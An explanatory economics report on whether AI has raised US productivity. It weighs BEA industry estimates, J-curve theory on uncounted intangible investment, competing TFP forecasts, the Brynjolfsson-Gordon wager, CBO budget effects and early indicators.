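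The most favourable official evidence that AI has raised productivity comes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) compared 61 private industries before and after 2021. They classed an industry as AI-intensive if it was in the top quarter of sectors by share of companies using AI in 2022. Relative to other industries and to past trends, total factor productivity (TFP) in the AI-intensive group grew 2.1 percentage points a year faster in 2022 and 2023. Labour productivity grew 1.3 points faster, though this estimate is less certain.

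An effect that large is hard to attribute to AI. A sector could count as AI-intensive if about 7% of its companies used the technology, including those that had only tested it. Unless the users were by far the biggest firms, each would have needed an enormous gain to raise the whole sector's TFP growth by two percentage points a year. About two fifths of the difference also comes from the other industries, where average TFP growth fell from 0.47% a year to −0.41%.

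The estimate is also fragile. When Highfill and Samuels classified industries by their AI use in 2018 instead of 2022, the TFP effect dropped to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. The two lists of AI-intensive sectors are the same except that the 2018 list has finance instead of education. Highfill and Samuels call their results preliminary and say they have yet to run a full set of checks.

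Other comparisons are weaker or mixed. Syverson plotted each sector's contribution to the pickup against its use of AI and found a positive relationship that could easily be due to chance. The correlation more than doubles without retail, which accelerated sharply with little AI, but he warns that dropping an inconvenient sector is "thin statistical ice". In a similar comparison, Li found that professional services had contributed more to growth than before the pandemic, but that information, finance and education, which also use a lot of AI, had not. In March, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* that Goldman Sachs had found no meaningful economy-wide relationship between the two, although it did find gains of around 30% in two particular uses.

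The information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres, has looked much stronger in newer data. Its output per worker rose 13.7% over the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.2% for the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The sector has averaged 7.7% a year since 2010, so about six points of the latest rise are unusual. It has 1.8% of US employment and produces roughly 5% of GDP, so six extra points would add between 0.1 and 0.3 points to national productivity growth, depending on which share is used as the weight. That is less than half of the national pickup, and it came years after the pickup began. Some of the sector's gain must also come from selling AI services to the rest of the economy, and those sales are little evidence of what the buyers gain.

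### The optimists' replies

Some economists find the evidence more persuasive. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, quoted by Ma, accepts that technology firms first cut staff because they had hired too many during the pandemic, but argues that the cuts have gone on too long for that to explain them, since these industries are now booming. Imas had earlier seen no effect in the aggregate statistics, but wrote in March 2026 that the newest figures showed signs of one.

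The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that sorts the past into periods of high and low productivity growth. The model's estimated probability that the US was in a high-growth period at the end of 2025 was 57% based on labour productivity and 21% based on utilization-adjusted TFP. Labour productivity pulled ahead of TFP in much the same way from mid-1996. Using data only up to 1997, the model's estimates were also inconclusive about the 1990s boom, even though it was well under way by then.

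So weak TFP at this stage doesn't rule out a boom, but it is hardly evidence for one, because a temporary rise in investment would look the same. Adjusted TFP has also fallen since the researchers ran the model, which has probably lowered the 21% figure.

The companies using AI by 2022 were probably too few to have raised national productivity growth much by themselves. The Census surveys that Highfill and Samuels use show that only 3.4% of companies used AI in 2018 and 5.2% in 2022. These low rates weaken the case that optimists could argue from the J-curve, that growth since 2022 is the delayed return on machine-learning systems firms installed in the 2010s.

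### A harvest in the middle of an investment boom

The last step of Brynjolfsson's argument also fits badly with his own theory. The harvest phase normally begins when growth in firms' uncounted investment slows. American firms don't seem to be near that point with AI. Carollo and colleagues report that adoption is growing rapidly and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, so most of the retraining and reorganisation presumably lies ahead. If uncounted investment is still accelerating, official figures are probably too low and the economy remains in the investment phase.

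The total factor productivity (TFP) figures do not look like the harvest phase of the J-curve, when returns on earlier intangible investment should inflate measured TFP growth. Utilization-adjusted TFP fell over the year to mid-2026, and if that figure is inflated, true TFP fell even further.

By the J-curve paper's estimates, the productivity boom of the late 1990s took place during an investment phase for software. Strong productivity growth in 2025 would therefore be just as compatible with an investment phase for AI as with a harvest phase.

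Brynjolfsson may have meant only that the firms he calls "a small cohort of power users", which hand whole workflows to AI agents, could be earning returns while most others are still investing. Syverson says it is too early to place AI on the J-curve with much precision.

If the harvest phase has begun, as Brynjolfsson suggests, any gain in measured TFP is partly overstated, while the 2.1% figure for output per hour could still be accurate or even too low. Anyone who accepts his reading should therefore discount a rise in TFP more heavily than a rise in labour productivity.

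The opposite reading, that hidden investment is masking a boom, also requires strong assumptions. To hide one percentage point of output growth a year for three years in a $30 trillion economy, uncounted investment would have to end up more than $900 billion above the level it would reach if it only grew as fast as output. Firms might be spending on this scale if AI comes with as many uncounted assets as computers seem to have, but the J-curve paper did not estimate a multiplier for AI.

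### What would count against the theory

Supporters of the J-curve theory can attribute weak productivity figures to the investment phase and strong ones to the later phase, when those investments raise measured output. Syverson writes that even if measured growth stayed slow while AI was in wide use, this would not show that AI was having no effect. He is right, but this also means that productivity figures alone can't refute the theory.

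The error formula is an accounting identity, so no observation could contradict it. But the theory also claims that firms are building a large amount of uncounted capital, that this investment is speeding up or slowing down at a given time, and that the capital eventually raises output. Testing these claims takes evidence from outside the productivity statistics, such as records of the hours staff spend on retraining and on redesigning their work, or the market values of firms that have invested heavily.

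| Observation | What it would count against |
|---|---|
| Measured growth is weak, and firms are spending little extra time on retraining and redesign | Hidden investment as the reason for the weakness |
| Uncounted investment levels off, and measured TFP growth doesn't pick up in the following years | The claim that the investment created productive assets |
| Firms that reorganised around AI do no better than similar firms that only bought the tools | The importance of uncounted assets for AI |
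| Uncounted investment is still accelerating faster than its accumulated stock can offset | The claim that the harvest has begun, but not the theory |
| In 2025 and 2026, productivity rises most where firms had kept surplus workers, whether or not they use AI | AI as the main cause of the pickup |

Waiting for the pay-off tests the J-curve theory only if someone sets a deadline, because the theory doesn't include one. Syverson notes that with earlier technologies, productivity could be understated for well over a decade. Economists can compare industries much sooner, once the detailed figures for 2025 are out.

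## Forecasting AI-driven growth and detecting it early

A forecast about AI and growth may concern how large the effect will eventually be, when it will arrive, or when it will appear in the statistics. Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* describes a Goldman Sachs forecast that separates these questions. The bank expected generative AI to raise US productivity by 15% over the ten years after firms had widely adopted it. Its economist Joseph Briggs thought AI would take a couple of years to show up in federal data.

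The J-curve is mainly a theory of when the statistics will show an effect. It also has some bearing on when the effect arrives, because firms must build the uncounted assets before they can benefit from them, but it has almost no bearing on how large the effect will eventually be.

### One formula, two very different forecasts

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu published a forecast of AI's effect on TFP, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel published another. Both used the same formula, and MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares what they put into it:

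TFP gain = exposed share of GDP × share profitable to automate × average cost saving × labour share

The exposed share is the part of GDP that comes from tasks AI could affect. The labour share converts a saving on labour costs into a saving on total costs.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
| Share of exposed tasks profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
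| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour share in exposed tasks | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain per year, percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 |

The difference in the exposed share alone triples the result, and the other inputs bring the difference to a factor of ten. No input describes how statisticians treat investment, so even a perfect estimate of the J-curve would not resolve the disagreement. The input most closely connected to the J-curve is the share of tasks that are profitable to automate, since firms will automate fewer tasks within the decade if reorganising around AI is expensive.

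A 2026 paper by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues applies a similar formula to the six years to 2030. Its modest, substantial and extreme scenarios give 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 points a year, a wider range than the gap between the two 2024 forecasts.

The formula also counts only savings on existing tasks, which raise productivity once. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of gain to the light bulb, which lifted productivity growth only while workplaces were still installing it. The electric dynamo had a longer effect because it kept improving and prompted other inventions, and the microscope made research more efficient. The paper finds that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope. If so, growth could exceed what the formula implies. Syverson writes in an essay for the Economic Innovation Group that earlier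 general-purpose technologies raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two.

Baily and his co-authors caution that the existing growth trend includes contributions from older information technology, and that these are fading. AI has to make up for that decline before overall growth can rise.

### How much growth could be hidden today

The J-curve paper's shortcut gives a rough idea of the present error:

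understatement = η·(gI − gK − gA)

Here η is uncounted investment as a share of total output, and the growth rates are those of uncounted investment, measured capital and measured TFP. There is no official figure for AI investment, so this example uses round numbers. It assumes that counted AI investment is 1% of GDP and that counted and uncounted investment both grow 40% a year, while capital grows 3% and TFP 1%. With an intangible multiplier of 5, each counted dollar comes with four uncounted ones, so η is about 3.8%. The understatement is then 0.038 × (40 − 3 − 1), or about 1.4 percentage points a year.

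| Multiplier | η | Understatement by the shortcut, points a year | After allowing for the fast-growing stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 3.8% | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 8.3% | 3.0 | 1.4 |

The shortcut gives exaggerated estimates in a boom because it assumes the stock of uncounted assets grows no faster than other capital. After investment had grown 40% a year for several years, that stock would also be growing at about 40% a year.

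The last column corrects for this, assuming that uncounted assets lose 20% of their value a year and must earn a 10% return on top. The stock then earns 30% of its value each year. To grow 40% despite losing 20%, it needs new investment equal to 60% of its value, so its earnings are half of what firms invest in it. With a multiplier of 5, those earnings are 2% of measured output. Multiplying by the 37-point difference in growth rates, and by 0.96 to convert to a share of total output, gives a correction of 0.7 points, which halves the understatement.

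The multiplier remains the weakest part of the calculation. The estimates for computers came from firms that owned the machines and reorganised around them. Cloud companies own much of today's AI hardware, while the customers that rent access to it do the reorganising. A dollar spent on a data centre may therefore bring more, or much less, uncounted investment than a dollar spent on an office computer did.

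These numbers limit what we can infer about the 2024 forecasts from weak productivity growth. Acemoglu's gain of 0.07 points a year is too small to detect in the national data under any of the multipliers. With a multiplier of 5, the error would hide all of Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points. With a multiplier of 2, most of their gain would be visible, so several years of weak growth would be evidence against their forecast, although much of a ten-year gain could still come late. The extreme scenario's gain of 2.1 points a year would be hard to miss once it was under way, because hiding it would take a multiplier of about 15.

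### A wager and a budget

Brynjolfsson has a $400 bet with Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University. Brynjolfsson wins if US productivity growth in private nonfarm business averages more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029 (McAfee, 2026, *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*). Gordon doubts that AI can automate enough tasks to matter much to the whole economy. He told Marketplace that smartphones and apps were minor compared with the replacement of horses by trucks.

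Brynjolfsson is probably ahead. If productivity had returned to its old trend of 1.5% a year by mid-2022, once the pandemic's distortions had passed, and has grown 2.2% a year since, as Syverson estimates, the running average to the third quarter of 2026 is about 1.9%. He would then need growth of about 1.5% a year for the rest of the decade to win. Whether a return to the growth rate of the 2010s would be enough depends on the estimate used for that decade. Gordon's 1.1% would leave the final average at about 1.7%, while Syverson's 1.5% would bring it almost exactly to the 1.8% threshold. In August 2026, 14 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* put the chance that growth exceeds the threshold at 66%.

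The wager is a poor test of either man's view of AI. Its terms don't mention AI, so a productivity pickup that began for other reasons counts in Brynjolfsson's favour. The J-curve could also make him lose even if he is right about the technology, because official output per hour is too low for as long as uncounted investment grows faster than output.

In its February 2026 outlook, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares nonpartisan forecasts for Congress, expects productivity to grow faster as businesses adopt generative AI (CBO, 2026). The boost is 0.1 percentage points a year from 2026 to 2036, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office’s Updated Projections* (2026), and Fortune (2026) reports that it would leave output 1% higher in 2036 than without AI. The CBO's forecast is close to Acemoglu's and far below Aghion and Bunel's.

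Luck's analysis for CSIS says this was the first such adjustment in the CBO's baseline. It also cites the agency's estimate that a lasting change of 0.1 percentage points in productivity growth changes deficits by about $300 billion over ten years. CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* projects deficits totaling $24.4 trillion for 2027–2036, so the AI assumption is worth a little over 1% of that total. If Aghion and Bunel were right, deficits would fall by about another $1.7 trillion, based on scaling up the same estimate.

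Luck's warning of a $2.2 trillion error assumes that all of the recent acceleration that came from slower growth in hours disappears. That corresponds to roughly 0.7 points of growth a year, seven times the AI adjustment. He also argues that his industry comparisons rule out the kind of effect that forecasters now assume, but data ending in 2024 can't rule out an effect of 0.1 points a year over the following decade.

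The J-curve's delay matters for the government budget even if AI is creating a great deal of value. Firms deduct the wages they pay for reorganisation as a current expense, which lowers their taxable profits. Much of the extra tax revenue would arrive only when the reorganisation began to earn money.

### Whether organisations will still set the pace

Electricity took about thirty years to produce its full productivity gains, largely because owners had to rebuild their factories around it. Researchers disagree about whether very capable AI would face a similar delay.

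Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that how quickly people and organisations change will limit the pace of its effects more than its capabilities will. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They don't treat such limits as permanent, and want researchers to work on making trials faster. Narayanan and Kapoor set out the underlying position in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

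Software is the best precedent for expecting AI's economic effects to arrive gradually. In a 2026 note, Narayanan writes that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release software only moderately faster. He expects people to give AI any work they understand well enough to specify, and to keep the work between those tasks, which is hard to formalise. On this view, even fully automating the tasks in most office jobs would produce no sudden jump. Chen and Stratton's finding of delays at code review is consistent with this account.

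*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes the opposing view, in which AI automates most AI research within a few years, progress speeds up, and the resulting systems far exceed the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. On this view, these systems transform the world very soon after they arrive, whereas electricity and the internet took decades.

This directly challenges the J-curve, because many of the assets that firms have to build are products of cognitive work, such as connecting software systems, documenting processes, designing better ones and training staff. Unlike an electric motor, a sufficiently capable AI could do most of this work itself.

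A milder version of the argument doesn't assume superintelligence. Brynjolfsson told Marketplace that he expects AI to pay off much faster than electricity did because people can use it without special equipment or skills. McAfee, who founded Workhelix with him and Rock, also expects generative AI to spread faster than earlier general-purpose technologies. He says the head of Anthropic confirmed to him that AI wrote essentially all of Claude Cowork, a product for delegating office work. In that case, AI built one of the tools that other firms need to use AI.

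The disagreement is mainly about which missing assets are slowest to build. AI can probably speed up software integration a great deal, because someone can check whether the result works. It can do less to speed up a regulator's approval, a union agreement or a manager's willingness to give up a department. Redesigning a company is also an open-ended task, and Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on such tasks and on those with easily checked answers. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

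That evidence favours the slow view for the systems firms have used so far, but we can't infer from it what much stronger systems would do. New companies might also avoid the problem, since they have little to reorganise. McElheran and colleagues found that younger factories had no significant loss from adopting AI, which lends that idea some support.

The two views imply different J-curves. If AI builds the missing assets cheaply, uncounted investment stays small and the gains appear in the statistics almost as they happen. If people have to do most of the work, the investment phase could last for many years. The figures would be most misleading in an intermediate case, where firms everywhere rushed into an expensive reorganisation at once.

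### What early indicators would show in each phase

An indicator helps to place AI on the J-curve only if it should look different in the investment phase and the harvest phase.

| Indicator | Investment phase | Harvest phase | What else could move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI equipment and data centres | Rises quickly | Levels off while output keeps growing | Financing trouble, or lower hopes |
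| Use of AI by firms | Spreads, but stays shallow | Reaches whole workflows | Surveys that count any use at all |
| Market value per dollar of AI capital at firms using AI | Rises ahead of profits | Profits catch up | Investor optimism, market power |
| Productivity in AI-exposed industries, compared with others | Similar or lower | Pulls ahead | Differences that predate AI |
| Capital's share of income | Held down by spending on reorganisation | Rises as uncounted assets earn a return | Market power, older trends |

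Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) cover most of these in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, the Federal Reserve's guide to public data on AI. In July, they judged that the economy was still in a "buildout phase". Investment was booming and more firms were using AI, but mostly lightly. Sectors more exposed to AI had somewhat higher productivity growth, though the pattern across high, medium and low exposure had been fairly consistent over time. They suggest watching for a widening gap between exposed and unexposed sectors, or for investment to start coinciding with productivity gains.

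A widening gap in measured productivity between AI-exposed industries and others would be good evidence that earlier intangible investment has begun to raise measured output. The lack of a widening gap is harder to interpret, because heavy uncounted investment lowers measured growth most in the industries that are reorganising fastest. Exposed industries could therefore be improving more than others and still show the same measured growth.

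Equipment spending is quick to measure, but a fall in it is hard to interpret. The harvest phase begins after uncounted investment slows, and hardware spending is only a proxy for that investment. Firms may stop buying servers because they have enough or because they no longer expect good returns, and in either case they may keep retraining staff.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks twelve series for signs of explosive growth in which capital largely replaces labour. In May 2026, two series showed strong evidence of it, three showed mild evidence and seven showed none. The seven included TFP growth and labour productivity growth.

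The two strong readings are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both were rising long before generative AI, so they are weaker evidence about AI than the label suggests. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* compares recent values with a range centred on each series' 2010 trend level, and counts a reading above 95% of that range as strong evidence. A series that only continues an old upward trend can therefore qualify. The lab does this on purpose, because it regards a persistent trend as evidence of takeoff.

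The lab left out the series most relevant to the J-curve, which is productivity growth that the standard accounts fail to capture. The economist William Nordhaus had proposed tracking it, but regular estimates are hard to find. The lab plans to add the series using its GDP-B project, which values the benefits consumers get from goods, including free ones, and so may still miss the assets that firms build for themselves.

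The lab's payroll data have shown a change sooner than the productivity figures. Since November 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown 2.0% a year in the least exposed. The gap is much smaller among workers of all ages, whose employment has grown 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed. Researchers still dispute the cause, and one study the lab cites attributes the decline in junior hiring to remote work. Even if AI is responsible, the figures don't show which phase of the J-curve firms are in, because firms could hire fewer beginners either while they are reorganising or after the reorganisation has raised productivity.

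Share prices respond fastest, but they move with investors' mood. CSIS describes a week in July 2026 when technology shares fell sharply as investors reconsidered their hopes for AI, though companies' processes and staff had changed little. Averages over several years would be more reliable. They should come from firms that use AI, because the value of a chipmaker or an AI developer mostly reflects its expected sales.

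### What the national accounts record

The US national accounts have no separate line for AI. They count its physical side under broader headings, such as computers, software and data-centre buildings, which also include ordinary office equipment. Soto and colleagues note that researchers can estimate the AI part by extending the pre-2023 trend and treating anything above it as AI, but that this method becomes less reliable as other trends change.

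AI investment adds less to GDP when the equipment is imported. When a company buys a foreign-made server, investment rises, but statisticians subtract the import, so the purchase itself adds almost nothing to GDP. Soto and colleagues combined investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, and adjusted for trade. They found that this investment made a meaningful contribution to growth from 2025 to early 2026, though the contribution varied a great deal from quarter to quarter and shrank when imports surged.

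The accounts measure the use of AI less well. A firm's subscription to an AI service is usually a running cost, like electricity, so any benefit appears in the output of the goods or services the firm sells. For services, statisticians often estimate the volume of output by dividing revenue by a price index. If a law firm uses AI to draft contracts and cuts its fees, and the price index misses part of the cut, the accounts will record too little output. This error is separate from the J-curve and need not reverse later.

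Under the 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts, the international standard, countries would treat data as an asset that firms produce and show AI separately within software. Countries expect to adopt the revision around the end of the decade. It would make the counted part of AI investment much easier to see, but countries would still record the cost of retraining staff and redesigning their work as a current expense rather than an investment. In the United States, the AI DATA Act, a bipartisan Senate bill that CSIS supports, would expand federal data collection on AI and require a yearly report on its effects on the labour force.
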